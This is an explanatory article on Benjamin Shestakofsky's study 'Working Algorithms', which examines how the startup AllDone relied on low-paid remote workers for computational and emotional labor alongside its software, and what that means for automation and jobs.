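# Benjamin Shestakofsky's "Working Algorithms" (2017) on software automation and human labor

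## The question, the company and the fieldwork

*Working Algorithms: Software Automation and the Future of Work* (2017), by Benjamin Shestakofsky, is a sociological study of what happened to human workers at a young software company as its use of automation grew. It was published in the journal *Work and Occupations*. Shestakofsky, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent 19 months working at the company, an online marketplace in San Francisco that he calls by the pseudonym AllDone. He argues that AllDone's software continued to need two kinds of human work: computational labor, in which people support algorithms or stand in for them, and emotional labor, in which people help users adapt to the software. Managers kept rearranging people and software into new combinations instead of perfecting the algorithms until they could replace the people, and Shestakofsky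 expects this continual change within firms to keep human labor relevant.

Shestakofsky's dissertation, *Working Algorithms* (2018), appeared a year after the article and shares its title, its fieldwork and much of its abstract. It follows AllDone at book length and says more about the company's investors and how the workers saw their jobs. The article won the American Sociological Association's 2019 W. Richard Scott Award, according to Shestakofsky's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). His later book on venture capital, *Behind the Startup* (University of California Press), draws on the same 19 months of fieldwork.

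### Joblessness or new kinds of work

For a long time, programmers could automate a task only if somebody could spell out its rules. They could do this for simple bookkeeping but not for recognizing a chair. Some chairs have four legs and some have none, some have arms or wheels, and although almost anyone can recognize a chair, it is very hard to list the attributes that make it one. Knowledge that people use but can't state as rules is called tacit knowledge. Shestakofsky takes the chair example from the economist David Autor and uses it to explain why machine learning alarmed so many people. An engineer could now give a program thousands of images marked "chair" or "not chair" and let it infer statistical patterns that approximate the rule nobody had managed to write.

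By the mid-2010s a number of economists, technologists and journalists had concluded that the old barrier to automation was falling and that mass joblessness could follow. Shestakofsky calls them discontinuity theorists because they expected the relation between work and technology to break with its past. They pointed to self-driving cars, speech recognition, and Watson, the computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Their best-known number came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computerization was in each of 702 occupations. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labeled cases and gives each new case a probability, and concluded that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk. Shestakofsky gives the horizon as 10 to 20 years, more than half of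 which has now passed. Because they made the estimate by occupation, it could not show how any particular employer would divide the tasks within a job between software and staff.

Predictions of this kind had a poor record. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that technology would allow a 15-hour workweek within a century, and *Time* magazine was warning of "The Automation Jobless" in 1961. The people Shestakofsky calls continuity theorists, of whom Autor is the most thorough, had an explanation for these failures. They argued that machines replace some workers but also create complementarity, in which people and machines make each other more useful. New industries also appear that nobody foresaw, and cheaper goods can raise demand enough to increase employment. In the nineteenth century, power looms took over an estimated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but people bought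 so much more cloth that the number of weaving jobs rose.

Autor also doubted that machine learning lived up to its publicity. Watson won its match, but it answered "Toronto" under the category "U.S. Cities", a mistake he thought no human player would make. Software that is right on average can still fail in ways that are hard to predict, and it is expensive to build and maintain. Autor therefore expected work that calls for judgment, persuasion or adapting to new situations to resist full automation for some time. He added that the jobs that grow up around machines are much harder to spot as they appear than the jobs machines take over, which make the news.

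In his 2015 essay *More Machinery, Less Labor?*, Shestakofsky takes a historical case from the historian Raphael Samuel's long 1977 survey of work in mid-Victorian Britain. Samuel wrote that the industrial revolution "created a whole new world of labour-intensive jobs", and Shestakofsky retells his account of the coal mines. Steam-driven fans and pumps let miners reach deeper coal. The larger mines needed more haulers, and their longer galleries meant more roofs to prop and more rails to lay. Blasting required more holes, which men bored by hand.

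Many Victorian business owners hired workers even when they could have bought machines. Paint makers resisted mechanical stoves throughout the century because hand production gave better results. Machinery was profitable only when it ran steadily and at large scale, whereas owners could hire workers when orders rose and dismiss them when orders fell. Carriage makers avoided fixed equipment because it would have made new designs harder to try. Shestakofsky found much the same reasoning at AllDone, but he notes that Victorian factories created their own cheap labor by stripping craft workers of their skill, while AllDone could hire cheaply in a poorer country over the internet.

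I would be careful not to conclude too much from this history, and the continuity theorists' own examples allow a stricter reading. Samuel's evidence shows that hand work and steam power grew side by side for a long time. American farming employed over 40 percent of US workers at the start of the twentieth century and about 2 percent a hundred years later. Most farm work disappeared, although work as a whole survived.

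Shestakofsky sided with Autor on the main point, but he complains in the dissertation that none of the continuity theorists had watched one organization over time as it built software and put it to use. The discontinuity theorists had not done so either. The continuity theorists had reasoned from economic history, run statistical models of tasks and occupations, or collected news reports and demonstrations of new technology. Older research gave him grounds for thinking that watching an organization mattered. In 1986 the organization scholar Stephen Barley described two hospital radiology departments that introduced CT scanners. The same technology changed people's roles differently in each department, depending on who there had the technical expertise.

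Shestakofsky names two exceptions to the complaint: a study of digital surveillance in long-haul trucking, and one of algorithmic aids in newsrooms and judges' chambers. Both are studies of workplaces that use software. He did his fieldwork at AllDone, which made software, so he was close to the decisions about what to automate and what to leave to people.

### How AllDone worked

A small group of recent college graduates started AllDone in 2009, in a San Francisco townhouse where they lived and worked. They wanted to build an "Amazon for local services", a single website where people could find a plumber, a wedding photographer or a math tutor. By the time of the fieldwork, the site covered more than 600 service categories.

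Shestakofsky describes the process through the example of a buyer who needs lawn care. She typed the service into a box and filled in a short form saying which tasks she wanted, how large the lawn was, and when and how often she needed the work. AllDone promised her quotes by email within 24 hours and sent her request to sellers in her area who might be able to do the job. A seller who wanted the job paid AllDone a fee to send her a quote with a price estimate and a pitch, and bore the risk that she would hire somebody else. The buyer and seller then dealt with each other directly, and AllDone took no formal responsibility for the outcome.

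Because the company earned its money from quotes, its San Francisco staff spent much of their time trying to get more of them. They constantly ran A/B tests, which show one group of users a changed page or email and another group the original. For instance, they tested subject lines for emails to sellers and kept the one that produced the most opened messages and quotes. Results were hard to predict. Once, engineers made a seemingly minor change to how strictly the software interpreted the distance sellers were willing to travel, and revenue appeared to double from one week to the next.

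By June 2013 more than 250,000 sellers had signed up with AllDone, and 25,000 of them sent at least one quote that month. The company was passing on over 100,000 buyers' requests a month, up 400 percent from the previous June. Its valuation eventually exceeded $1 billion.

Three teams ran it, and they had little in common:

| | San Francisco | Philippines | Las Vegas area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
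| Size | About 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Work | Engineering, design, marketing, business and operations | Routine data processing | Telephone contact with users |
| Place of work | A shared loft office | Their own homes | Their own homes |
| Status | Full-time employees, with stock options | Contractors, generally full-time and open-ended | Contractors, generally full-time and open-ended |
| Who they were | Graduates of selective colleges, nearly all in their 20s, all but two of them men | Mostly college-educated, aged 20 to 40, over two-thirds women | Almost all women, mostly middle-aged and without degrees |

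AllDone's contractors in the Philippines earned about $2 an hour, while a chef trained in French cuisine cooked lunch every day for the staff in San Francisco. AllDone found the contractors through oDesk, an online freelance platform, but kept them on long term and organized them in an ordinary hierarchy with team leaders. In *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup* (Au, 2024), Shestakofsky said that remote contractors made up 92 percent of the workforce and held no stock options, so they had no share in the wealth created by the company's rising value.

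### From unpaid intern to manager

In participant observation, a researcher joins a group, takes part in its daily life and keeps systematic notes. When Shestakofsky came to AllDone in February 2012, he planned to study the relation between workplace culture and commitment among young technology workers, rather than automation. A friend introduced him to a co-founder, who gave him research access in exchange for one day a week of work as an unpaid intern.

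Shestakofsky's first project as an intern was to write questions for the forms that buyers used to request services. Buyers were more likely to submit a request if the form asked specific questions about the job, but 60 percent of the service categories had no such questions yet. Managers had started writing them months earlier and given up less than halfway through, although finishing could bring in an estimated $10,000 a month. The work was very dull, which helps to explain why the managers were so pleased to have him.

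Within a month the co-founder offered Shestakofsky a paid, part-time position. An assignment with the team in the Philippines then drew his attention to how much of AllDone's apparent automation relied on people, and the research changed direction. A few months later he withdrew from graduate school for a year to work full-time as director of customer support and operations manager. He oversaw the customer support teams in the Philippines and Las Vegas and relayed information between them and headquarters. He visited the Philippines three times and Las Vegas nine times. He took notes at his work computer as things happened and began writing them up each night on the subway home.

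After Shestakofsky left AllDone in August 2013, he went back through his notes and divided the history into three phases, which differ mostly in the company's relation to its investors. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies over several rounds of funding and profit if the stakes gain value, so a startup's managers are always working toward whatever will persuade the next investor. From February to July 2012, AllDone used its first round of venture capital to attract more users. From August 2012 to February 2013, executives turned to revenue, partly to keep the company in business and partly to win a second round. They secured that round, and from March 2013 they pursued growth and revenue together.

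The phases let Shestakofsky compare how AllDone used people under different strategies. But he drew the boundaries between phases afterward, and he had no second company in which the software improved while the strategy stayed the same. That makes it hard to separate the effect of investors' demands from the effects of growth. His stated aim is to use one closely observed case to correct and extend existing theory, and he does not present AllDone as representative of startups.

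Working as a manager gave Shestakofsky an unusually wide view of the firm. He told Au that an intern at the margins could not have seen how its parts fitted together, or how differently the teams responded to the same pressures. The job also taught him things he could not have learned by asking. Emails that the remote teams could not resolve came to him, and answering angry customers gave him some idea of what the phone agents in Las Vegas went through. He also held stock options, and sometimes caught himself daydreaming with his colleagues about getting rich.

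Shestakofsky could not see how the contractors in the Philippines and Las Vegas talked when no manager was present, and he calls the result "an ethnography of the managerial eye". In one episode from the dissertation, a phone agent he calls Tanya, who was in conflict with her team leader, asked to speak to him in confidence. As a researcher, he wanted to hear what she thought of the job and the pay. But he decided that a manager in his position would not go around the team leader, so he passed Tanya's message on to the team leader and did not speak with Tanya privately. The team leader later fired Tanya. Some former colleagues spoke to him more openly after he left the company, but his descriptions of the remote teams' cultures rest mainly on what people were willing to show him as a manager.

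Shestakofsky helped run the arrangements he was studying, which weakens some of his findings more than others. He is a well-placed witness on why managers gave a task to people when they might have had software written for it, since he attended the weekly meetings and wrote many of the instructions himself. His account of how contented the contractors were deserves more caution. He tried to limit his influence by keeping to his predecessors' policies and asking subordinates for their views before giving his own. But he departed from neutrality where the contractors' conditions troubled him, getting them advance notice of changes to the product and arguing without success for a raise for the Las Vegas team.

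## Computational labor: people who support or stand in for software

In his dissertation, Shestakofsky uses "computation" to mean transforming information according to fixed rules, which both computers and people can do. Computational labor is the part that people do, such as copying facts from websites into spreadsheets, labeling images and transcribing audio. He later called it "data work" in *Cleaning up data work* (2024), an article based on the same fieldwork.

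In early 2012, AllDone had new venture capital, a growing number of competitors and four software engineers. Executives wanted to expand quickly and needed more engineers to do so, but recruiting took up at least half of the existing engineers' time. The product manager reported that they had "accomplished very little" of what they meant to build that quarter. Shestakofsky calls this machine lag, a situation in which developers want more than their software and resources can deliver. Yet buyers' requests rose by almost 50 percent that quarter and by another 75 percent in the next. He credits this growth to the team in the Philippines, which did by hand much of what the engineers had no time to automate.

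### Writing programs for people

The Philippine team began with the job of correcting spelling in sellers' profiles. Many sellers were better at their trades than at describing them, and the co-founders had been correcting the profiles themselves. They advertised the proofreading on oDesk and gave applicants a sample task. The fastest applicant, who also had the best English, was a woman near Manila whom Shestakofsky calls Veronica. She had asked for 90 percent less than the American applicants. She later ran the whole Philippine team, and workers' friends and relatives became an important source of recruits.

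Before the team could take on a new task, somebody in San Francisco had to write instructions for it. The company called this "process engineering", and as operations manager Shestakofsky did more of it than anyone. He wrote in plain English, sometimes adding pictures, a video or a decision tree, and tried to cover every case that might come up. Team leaders in the Philippines then "debugged" the draft by going through the task and asking about anything unclear, and he revised the text. Workers carried out the final instructions, often through web portals that engineers had built for the purpose. Team leaders also answered most of the workers' questions, so few questions reached San Francisco. The team completed more than 10,000 small tasks a day this way.

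The instructions, though meant to leave nothing to the imagination, can't have spelled out every step, because a programmer could then have turned them into code. An instruction to find a journalist's email address, for example, works only because the reader already knows what a contact page looks like and can tell a reporter from an advertiser. The 200 workers used the written rules to do a task in roughly the same way, and relied on tacit knowledge for what the rules left out.

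Pay averaged $2.50 an hour across the team, including managers, and about $2 for ordinary team members. The average work week was 31 hours. Some workers earned a piece rate (a fixed sum per completed task), and all supplied their own computers and internet connections.

Managers also needed the team to be reliable, since much of the matching had to happen during American business hours. Failing to log enough hours was the most common reason for dismissal. Only a handful of the 200 workers left in a typical month, which Shestakofsky attributes largely to a lack of better alternatives. Call center shifts in the Philippines usually ran from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the commute could take two hours. Malinda, a trained nurse who had spent three years in a call center, could work for AllDone from home and fit her hours around her two children, although her day started at 3 a.m. But AllDone didn't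 provide health coverage, pay into workers' social security accounts, or give them the proof of employment they needed to get credit. Team managers also reported that many workers were bored.

### Non-routine tasks

AllDone gave some work to people because nobody could easily write software for it. Shestakofsky's main case is a publicity campaign from early 2012. The company wanted to appear higher in search results, and search engines rank a page higher when respected websites link to it. AllDone surveyed its sellers about business conditions where they lived, published the results, and tried to persuade other sites to link to them. It paid a public relations firm $30,000 to approach news organizations.

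Two managers tried another method at the same time. They had a team leader in the Philippines recruit about two dozen workers to find every person and outlet in the United States that might publish a story about local business. The workers recorded a name, email address, Twitter handle and affiliation for each one. Every website laid out these details differently, so the search was very hard to program but fairly easy for a person. The workers collected about 50,000 contacts, including journalists, bloggers, politicians and think tanks. They then put the entries into a standard format so that a manager could use software to send each contact a "personalized" email. Finally, they logged the replies and followed up with people who had not answered.

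The project took over 11,000 hours of work across three and a half months and produced hundreds of links. Shestakofsky reports that it yielded 50 times as many stories as the public relations firm obtained, at a third of the cost. That cost is hard to reconcile with his figures for pay, since 11,000 hours at $2 an hour come to $22,000, nearly three-quarters of the firm's fee, before counting any manager's time. He compares the project with the firm rather than with a program and describes no attempt to automate the search, so the claim that software would have done it badly rests on his judgment, though a plausible one for 2012.

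When the campaign ended, managers dismissed some of the workers and moved others to different teams. But people in San Francisco had seen what such a group could do and began to find more work for it, such as collecting contacts at university computer science departments to advertise AllDone's job openings. Managers soon made it a permanent "special projects" team. In his essay on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, Shestakofsky explains that another company might assign engineers to write a program that collects data from the web, whereas AllDone could "throw bodies at the problem" at a moment's notice. Some of the projects would never have existed without the team, because no engineer would have had time for them.

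### Workarounds

AllDone also tried to attract buyers by filling its pages with the phrases they typed into search engines, such as "affordable tutor". Software could produce this text in bulk, but search companies ran their own software to detect machine-written filler and penalized sites that contained it, so AllDone had people write the text instead. A portal showed each writer a description of a seller and the most popular search phrases for that seller's service, and the writer composed a short text around them. Engineers then added the texts to thousands of automatically generated pages.

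Researchers usually apply the word "workaround" to users who outwit a system's designers, like Uber drivers who learn to game the software that assigns them passengers. In this case, the user was the company, which was trying to get around the search engines. People had an advantage because their writing varied in ways that the detection software did not flag.

The writers produced about 50,000 descriptions a month. In the second quarter of 2012 the team grew from 37 to 53 and almost doubled its output, helped by a switch from hourly pay to a piece rate. If 53 writers worked the Philippine team's average hours, each finished about seven descriptions an hour. At the team's average pay, a description would have cost the company roughly 36 cents.

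### Reverse substitution

The most important job AllDone gave to people was connecting buyers with sellers, its basic function. Buyers had no way of knowing that a person in the Philippines would handle their requests. Each request appeared in a web portal, where a worker first checked whether it looked genuine. (In one invented example from the CASTAC essay, Mickey Mouse of Orlando is looking for a dog trainer for Pluto.) If the request passed, the worker saw a list of local sellers in related categories and selected all those who seemed suitable. Software then notified those sellers by email or text message.

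Engineers believed they could automate this but thought their time was better spent elsewhere. Shestakofsky calls the result reverse substitution, in which people take over a routine task that software could do, because the software would cost too much or take too long to build. In its account of the article, the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia gives speed as the reason, since hiring workers could be quicker than perfecting an algorithm. The matching team grew from 30 to 68 people in the first half of 2012 and eventually had nearly 100 trained workers, who covered the job around the clock.

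Reverse substitution also let engineers test an idea before they built software for it. One engineer, Bill, wondered whether buyers would contact a seller more often if the seller's AllDone page linked to reviews on Yelp, a site where consumers rate businesses. Yelp offered programming tools for adding its information to other websites, but Bill did not want to learn them for a feature that might fail. Instead, workers in the Philippines looked up 9,000 sellers on Yelp by hand and recorded what they found. Bill put some of this information on AllDone's pages, saw no statistically significant effect on buyers, and dropped the idea.

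### What it would have cost to automate

The managers' choice can be put as a simple inequality. Automating a task pays when

building cost + upkeep + profit lost on other projects < wages saved.

At average pay and hours, the 68 people on the matching team cost about $5,300 a week (68 people × 31 hours × $2.50 an hour), or roughly $274,000 a year. Shestakofsky does not say what matching software would have cost, so the engineering figures that follow are made up for illustration.

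Suppose two engineers, each costing $3,000 a week, needed six months to build the software. Building it would cost $156,000, and upkeep would then take half of one engineer's time, or $1,500 a week. If the software replaced the whole team, AllDone would save about $3,800 a week after upkeep and recover the building cost in about 41 weeks. Two years after the engineers started, it would be about $138,000 ahead.

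On these numbers, automation pays for itself even against wages of $2.50 an hour. But it would have taken two engineers, half of the engineering staff in early 2012, away from other projects. If they could have earned AllDone more than $138,000 in those six months on other work, beyond the cost of employing them, the company was right to keep matching by hand. A startup that has to impress investors soon may also care little about savings that arrive in the second year.

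Automation becomes more attractive as a company grows, because total wages rise with the number of requests while the cost of building the software stays about the same. At the same pay and hours, a matching team of 100 would have cost $7,750 a week. More funding also lets a company hire more engineers, so each automation project takes less time away from their other work.

Managers at AllDone knew that much of their reliance on human workers depended on low wages. Over dinner, Carter, the company's president, said that without cheap labor in the Philippines they would automate matching and the sorting of sellers into categories, and would give up proofreading and search-engine writing. A colleague, Adam, added that they could already automate background checks with a short script, but that it was "just not worth it because Team Philippines is so cheap". AllDone's use of people for matching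 and background checks is therefore evidence about the price of labor and the shortage of engineers, but little evidence about the limits of software.

Cheap labor also weakened the incentive to make the work efficient. Team leaders in the Philippines sent in lists of faults in the web portals, but engineers ignored the lists for long periods. Shestakofsky's notes record only one occasion when an engineer asked a team leader how to make a portal work better.

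### After the engineers automated matching

In 2013, AllDone used its second round of venture capital to hire more engineers and began to automate the vetting and matching of requests, which occupied nearly half of the 200 workers in the Philippines. These workers had already produced the training data for machine learning, because the system had recorded each request they rejected and each seller they selected. The engineers used these records to train one model to predict which requests a person would reject, based on the request's text and other data attached to it. They trained another to predict which kinds of sellers a person would choose for a given type of request in a given place.

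Carter asked Ross, who led the matching team, to plan to dismiss a significant part of it. The co-founders contacted other startups, hoping one would take on the workers. But the expected cuts never happened. The engineers needed time to test and refine the models, and the number of requests kept rising, so the matching team stayed busy even as its share of the matches shrank. By the time the automation was complete, managers had found new tasks for some of the people it displaced. Shestakofsky doesn't say how many people got new tasks or what happened to the others.

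Several of the new tasks again relied on tacit knowledge. Some workers checked buyers' requests for private information to decide whether AllDone could display them publicly. Others checked whether businesses the company hoped to recruit offered the relevant services, because the model for this job had a confidence rate of only 70 percent. Workers also screened messages between buyers and sellers after AllDone changed how it charged sellers. In a one-off project, they rated 2,000 quotes to show managers where sellers needed help.

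People also continued to stand in for software that did not exist yet. The company wanted to offer sellers a feature that automatically sent quotes to suitable buyers. In the first trials, workers in the Philippines sent these "automatic" quotes by hand from each seller's account and reviewed sellers' refund requests. The results were promising, so engineers wrote the feature into code, ending human work that had been temporary from the start.

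The Philippine team grew to about 800 people and then shrank to about 450. Shestakofsky had left the company by then, but he stayed in touch with people there and gives enough figures to break the change down:

| | Mid-2013 | About two years later | About three years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineers in San Francisco | 8 | 50 | 100 |
| Workers in the Philippines | 200 | 800 | 450 |
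| Of these, search-engine writers | Not given (53 in mid-2012) | 600 | About 300 |
| Everyone else in the Philippines | Not given | About 200 | About 150 |

Writers account for most of the growth. By late 2015, software was generating part of each description, and the writers added just enough human variation to get past the search engines. Automation made each writer more productive, and AllDone responded by employing far more of them, much as cheaper cloth once led to more jobs for weavers. But demand for their work depended on how search companies ranked pages. When the descriptions seemed to have less effect on search results, AllDone cut the writing team in half.

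If the writing team still had about 50 people in mid-2013, then about 150 people were doing everything else, about the same number as three years later. Over that period AllDone automated its largest manual job and hired more than 90 engineers. New tasks therefore seem to have appeared about as fast as engineers automated old ones, which supports Shestakofsky's claim that human work persisted. But the workforce in the Philippines shrank relative to the engineering staff, from 25 workers per engineer in 2013 to between four and five by the end.

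## Emotional labor: people who help users adapt to software

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the idea of emotional labor in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors. A flight attendant has to stay warm toward a rude passenger, and a bill collector may have to sound harsher than he feels. Both are paid to manage their own feelings, expressions and tone of voice to produce a feeling in someone else. Shestakofsky applies the idea to AllDone's telephone agents in the Las Vegas area, whose job was to make sellers trust the website enough to keep paying for it.

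Shestakofsky calls the problem these workers dealt with "human lag", meaning users' reluctance or inability to accept how the software works. The term covers both a seller who can't follow the payment rules and one who follows them easily but thinks they are unfair. "Lag" suits the second seller less well, because that seller has kept up with the rules and simply disagrees with them.

### Why e-mail was not enough

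Until mid-2012, an e-mail team in the Philippines provided most customer support. Its 20 agents often handled well over 10,000 messages a week and answered more than 70 percent of them within two hours. If they worked the Philippine team's average hours, they had less than four minutes for each message. To keep up, they chose from dozens of replies that managers in San Francisco had written in advance and edited them as needed. Some users complained that a "robot" had answered them. A few agents also telephoned users, but the connections were poor, and noise from motorcycles or chickens could drown out the conversation. Some users objected to Filipino accents and demanded to speak to an American.

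Managers didn't worry much about this while AllDone was mainly trying to grow. Agents refunded any seller who asked, so sellers had little to argue about. But once executives set out to more than double monthly revenue within six months, every refund and every seller who gave up counted against the target. They decided to make the support number easier to find and to have the Las Vegas team take the calls. Until then, that team's leader, Carol, and nine other agents had been phoning buyers to confirm their requests.

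AllDone paid these agents $10 an hour without benefits, and they supplied their own computers. Carter, the company's president, said each worker cost a third to a half of what other call centers typically spent. He explained that the company was short of cash and had not committed to keeping the team. At least half of the agents ran small businesses on the side. One worked in a converted closet in the Las Vegas heat because she couldn't afford to leave the air conditioning on.

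Royer (2020), in *Research summary*, connects women's role in this work with the old habit of treating them as natural support and care workers. Carter joked that "middle-aged women are what makes AllDone work."

### Confused and disappointed sellers

Shestakofsky divides the agents' work into building, repairing and preserving trust. To build trust, agents usually had to explain the product. AllDone had designed its pages to get sellers through signup quickly, with as little complicated information as possible, and many finished with no idea what they had joined.

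While Shestakofsky was sitting in Carol's home office, a seller named Ted called and asked for Theresa. Carol worked out that Theresa was a buyer whose request AllDone had forwarded to Ted. Ted did not know what a request was. He also refinished furniture, whereas Theresa wanted upholstery. Carol explained how the marketplace worked, and Ted asked whether it would cost him $1.99. She said it would if he chose to answer Theresa. The call lasted 15 minutes and ended with Ted promising to talk to his colleague about how they would use AllDone.

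Repairing trust was harder because these sellers had already paid for quotes and got nothing back. Several suspected AllDone of passing on worthless requests or inventing them. More than one seller pointed out that if five wedding photographers paid to answer a bad request, AllDone made $75 while the photographers had no chance of a job.

Phil, a seller in Miami, wanted the company to refund everything he had ever paid. Nancy, who looked after the most valuable accounts, consulted Carol. Carol first asked whether Phil wrote to buyers personally or sent them all the same message, since agents often traced a seller's failures to sloppy quotes. Nancy thought his messages were good. Carol told her to refund one month, and answered "You can Nancy him!" when Nancy mentioned how loudly he had screamed.

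Carol meant that Nancy should listen to Phil, reassure him and persuade him to carry on. Agents also used what they called "tough love". Nancy would ask an angry contractor whether he won every job he bid for outside AllDone, and when he admitted that he didn't, she told him AllDone was no different. The comparison was often fair, but it taught sellers to blame themselves for poor results, and in Phil's case the agents had looked for a fault in his quotes and found none.

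### From subscriptions to coins

The phone team's largest test came when AllDone changed how it charged sellers. In 2011, AllDone had introduced subscriptions, which let a seller send unlimited quotes for a flat monthly fee. Sellers sent many more quotes, which helped AllDone win its first major investment. But by mid-2012, buyers' requests were growing much faster than revenue. A subscriber who had answered 10 requests a month the year before could now answer 20 for the same fee.

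AllDone tried two other models first. In one, sellers paid a commission when a buyer hired them, but AllDone didn't process buyers' payments and couldn't check whether sellers reported their jobs honestly. In the other, sellers offered fixed packages, such as four hours with a DJ, but few buyers were interested. Executives then settled on "coins", an internal currency that sellers bought from AllDone and spent on each quote.

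A subscriber's monthly bill had been a fixed fee. Under the new system it was

price per quote × number of quotes,

so coins cost a seller more whenever the number of quotes exceeded the old fee divided by the price per quote. Take a photographer who had paid $30 a month and now pays $15 a quote (both figures are invented). She breaks even at two quotes. If she sends 20, her bill rises to $300, ten times what it was. The increase fell hardest on the most active sellers, who were also the ones AllDone could least afford to lose. Executives expected some of them to pay up to ten times as much.

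Engineers first announced the change to a handful of sellers by automated e-mail, and the replies were overwhelmingly hostile. Adam, the director of engineering, suggested calling the most valuable subscribers instead. Carol and Nancy made nearly 100 trial calls. Carol reported that most sellers were "very angry" and thought AllDone was being greedy, but that she and Nancy had talked most of them into trying coins, typically in 15 or 20 minutes.

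Shestakofsky, who managed the team by then, forwarded her report to headquarters with a warning about how brutal the calls had been. But Adam replied that if the agents could consistently persuade angry users to try the new system, this was "a really good use of the phone team".

The trials lasted about four months. Agents passed sellers' reactions to San Francisco, where the product team lowered the price of a coin, wrote a new refund policy and cut the number of sellers who could quote on one request from ten to five. AllDone then introduced coins across the whole site over five weeks, during which the agents contacted nearly 5,000 high-value subscribers. Sellers insulted them for eight hours a day, and every agent cried at some point.

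If each call lasted as long as the trial calls, 5,000 conversations would take 1,250 to 1,700 hours. Ten people working 40 hours a week for five weeks would provide 2,000 hours of labor, which would cost $20,000 at $10 an hour. Revenue climbed, and investors soon put another $12.5 million into the company. Carter later wrote that AllDone "absolutely could not have made this critical transition without Vegas."

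The agents also played a hidden part in that investment. Engineers had set the software to flag requests from e-mail domains that might belong to venture capital firms, and the agents phoned suitable sellers to make sure these buyers got quotes quickly.

### Help or persuasion

The calls met a need for human contact. A help page would not have helped Ted much. Shestakofsky told Au that many sellers were older people who were skilled at their trades but struggled to set up an online profile, and that half an hour or more with a person could make them feel "heard, seen, and understood". Some grew so attached to an agent that they called every week, and agents gave out their direct extensions although managers had advised them not to. Sellers also won some concessions by complaining during the coin trials. Still, AllDone had created much of the need for human contact by leaving explanations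 out of its signup pages.

The coin calls were different because most of the sellers' anger was about the price, and adapting to the software meant agreeing to pay more for it. Adam admitted in an internal e-mail that AllDone was asking people to pay five to ten times as much "for the same thing". His wording is blunter than the description in Omnia, where agents persuade subscribers to try "more costly services". In *Making Platforms Work*, Shestakofsky and Kelkar (2020) compare AllDone with edX, a nonprofit provider of online courses, and give this part of the job a better name, relationship labor. They mean work in which a platform's staff talk with users to win their consent and bring their behavior into line with the company's interests.

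Many sellers did not agree for long. Half of those who had sent five or more quotes a month before the change sent none afterward. Shestakofsky takes the drop as a sign of widespread dissatisfaction, though some of these sellers would no doubt have left anyway, and he doesn't say how many sellers normally left.

Revenue could still rise. Suppose AllDone had 100 subscribers like the invented photographer, together paying $3,000 a month. If half leave and the rest cut back from 20 quotes to 10, the remaining 50 pay $150 each, or $7,500 in total, which is two and a half times the original revenue. Higher revenue is therefore poor evidence that the agents preserved sellers' trust.

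It's also hard to tell how much the telephone added. Adam based his case against e-mail on a first test of 11 messages, five of which drew negative replies. On the phone, he said, sellers were upset but willing to try coins. He was comparing written complaints with spoken promises, and people find it harder to refuse a friendly caller than to ignore an e-mail. AllDone ran experiments on its subject lines, but Shestakofsky doesn't report how many of the phoned and e-mailed sellers were still buying coins months later. The calls probably kept some sellers who would otherwise have left in anger. The number is unknown, but the calls cost about $20,000, so they did not need to keep many sellers to pay for themselves.

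### Policing the new rules

The coin system soon created more work for people in the Philippines. Subscribers had been able to answer a vague request with a "quote" that only asked for details, at no extra cost, but now every such message cost coins. One attorney who had passed up 13 requests complained that they left out whether the case was contested, whether there were children, and which county it was in. Sharon, an agent in Las Vegas, had alerted Shestakofsky to the problem before the five-week introduction ended.

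The product team responded with a feature that let sellers ask a buyer questions before paying to send a quote. Some sellers immediately avoided paying at all by putting a price or a telephone number in the question. AllDone published rules, but these sellers ignored them. Engineers wrote filters to remove telephone numbers and e-mail addresses, and sellers got past them by spelling out the digits ("seven seven zero") or writing "[at]" and "[dot]". Honest sellers who noticed the cheating sent angry messages about it to the buyer and to AllDone.

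The company finally had workers in the Philippines read every question and answer, day and night, before passing it on. They deleted or edited whatever broke the rules and also corrected sellers' spelling. The filters of the time looked for patterns of characters, while a person could use tacit knowledge to recognize what a seller was trying to do.

Shestakofsky uses this sequence to show why AllDone kept needing human workers. A product change upset users, agents calmed them, AllDone added a feature to address their complaints, and the feature then needed its own workers. But AllDone needed people to read the messages because it charged sellers for contact with a buyer and had to stop them from making contact for free. The commission model would have needed policing too, since sellers could have hidden the jobs they won.

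### Salt Lake City

After the coin calls, the Las Vegas agents received modest bonuses. When they heard about the new investment, they expected raises, because Carol had always told them that pay would improve once the company could afford it. Carter put the matter off for weeks. Meanwhile, Tanya, the agent the team leader had fired, had complained to the tax authorities that AllDone had misclassified her as a contractor, and the company's lawyer agreed with her. AllDone moved the team onto an outside firm's payroll, and Carter argued that the extra taxes and fees were already costing enough. The San Francisco staff celebrated the investment with a trip to wine country and $500 each in cash, as much as an agent earned in 50 hours. Carol eventually got her agents $12 an hour, after breaking down in tears in front of Jennifer, the new head of operations.

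In early 2014, Jennifer and the head of sales started a second phone team near Salt Lake City. They recruited experienced staff whom another startup was laying off, put them in a proper office, and gave them better pay and benefits than the Las Vegas agents had. AllDone closed the Las Vegas team that August. The Salt Lake City office quickly passed 100 people and reached nearly 250 by 2017. Its staff also did sales work, so helping or calming sellers doesn't account for all of this growth.

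However, they had many sellers to calm. AllDone had begun to use machine learning to decide which sellers should receive each request, and some who had complained of too many requests now complained of too few. Brett, who led the engineers on this project, was also preparing software that would charge more for requests it predicted would be popular. He knew before its release that it would upset sellers, and he was counting on the Salt Lake City team to keep their trust.

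## Does human labor persist as AI advances?

Shestakofsky makes a general argument from cases like Brett's pricing software. A young company competes for customers and investors, so its managers keep changing what they want the product to do. After each change, the software can't yet do what the new goal requires, or users won't yet accept how it works. Managers want these problems solved quickly, and people can often do that sooner or more cheaply than engineers can write code. Engineers may automate the task later, but by then the company has new goals, and the automation may have upset users or produced results that somebody has to check.

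Better software would not have ended the changes, because buyers, sellers and the company wanted different things. AllDone used to send each request to every eligible seller and accept the first five quotes, which frustrated sellers in cities with hundreds of competitors. The engineers then wrote software that predicted how many sellers it had to notify to get three quotes within 24 hours and notified only that many, which set off the complaints about too few requests. Brett told Shestakofsky that there were "no easy answers", since no algorithm could find "one clear right way" to balance everyone's interests.

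The argument can be written as a simple formula:

tasks in human hands = new tasks per month × months before each is automated.

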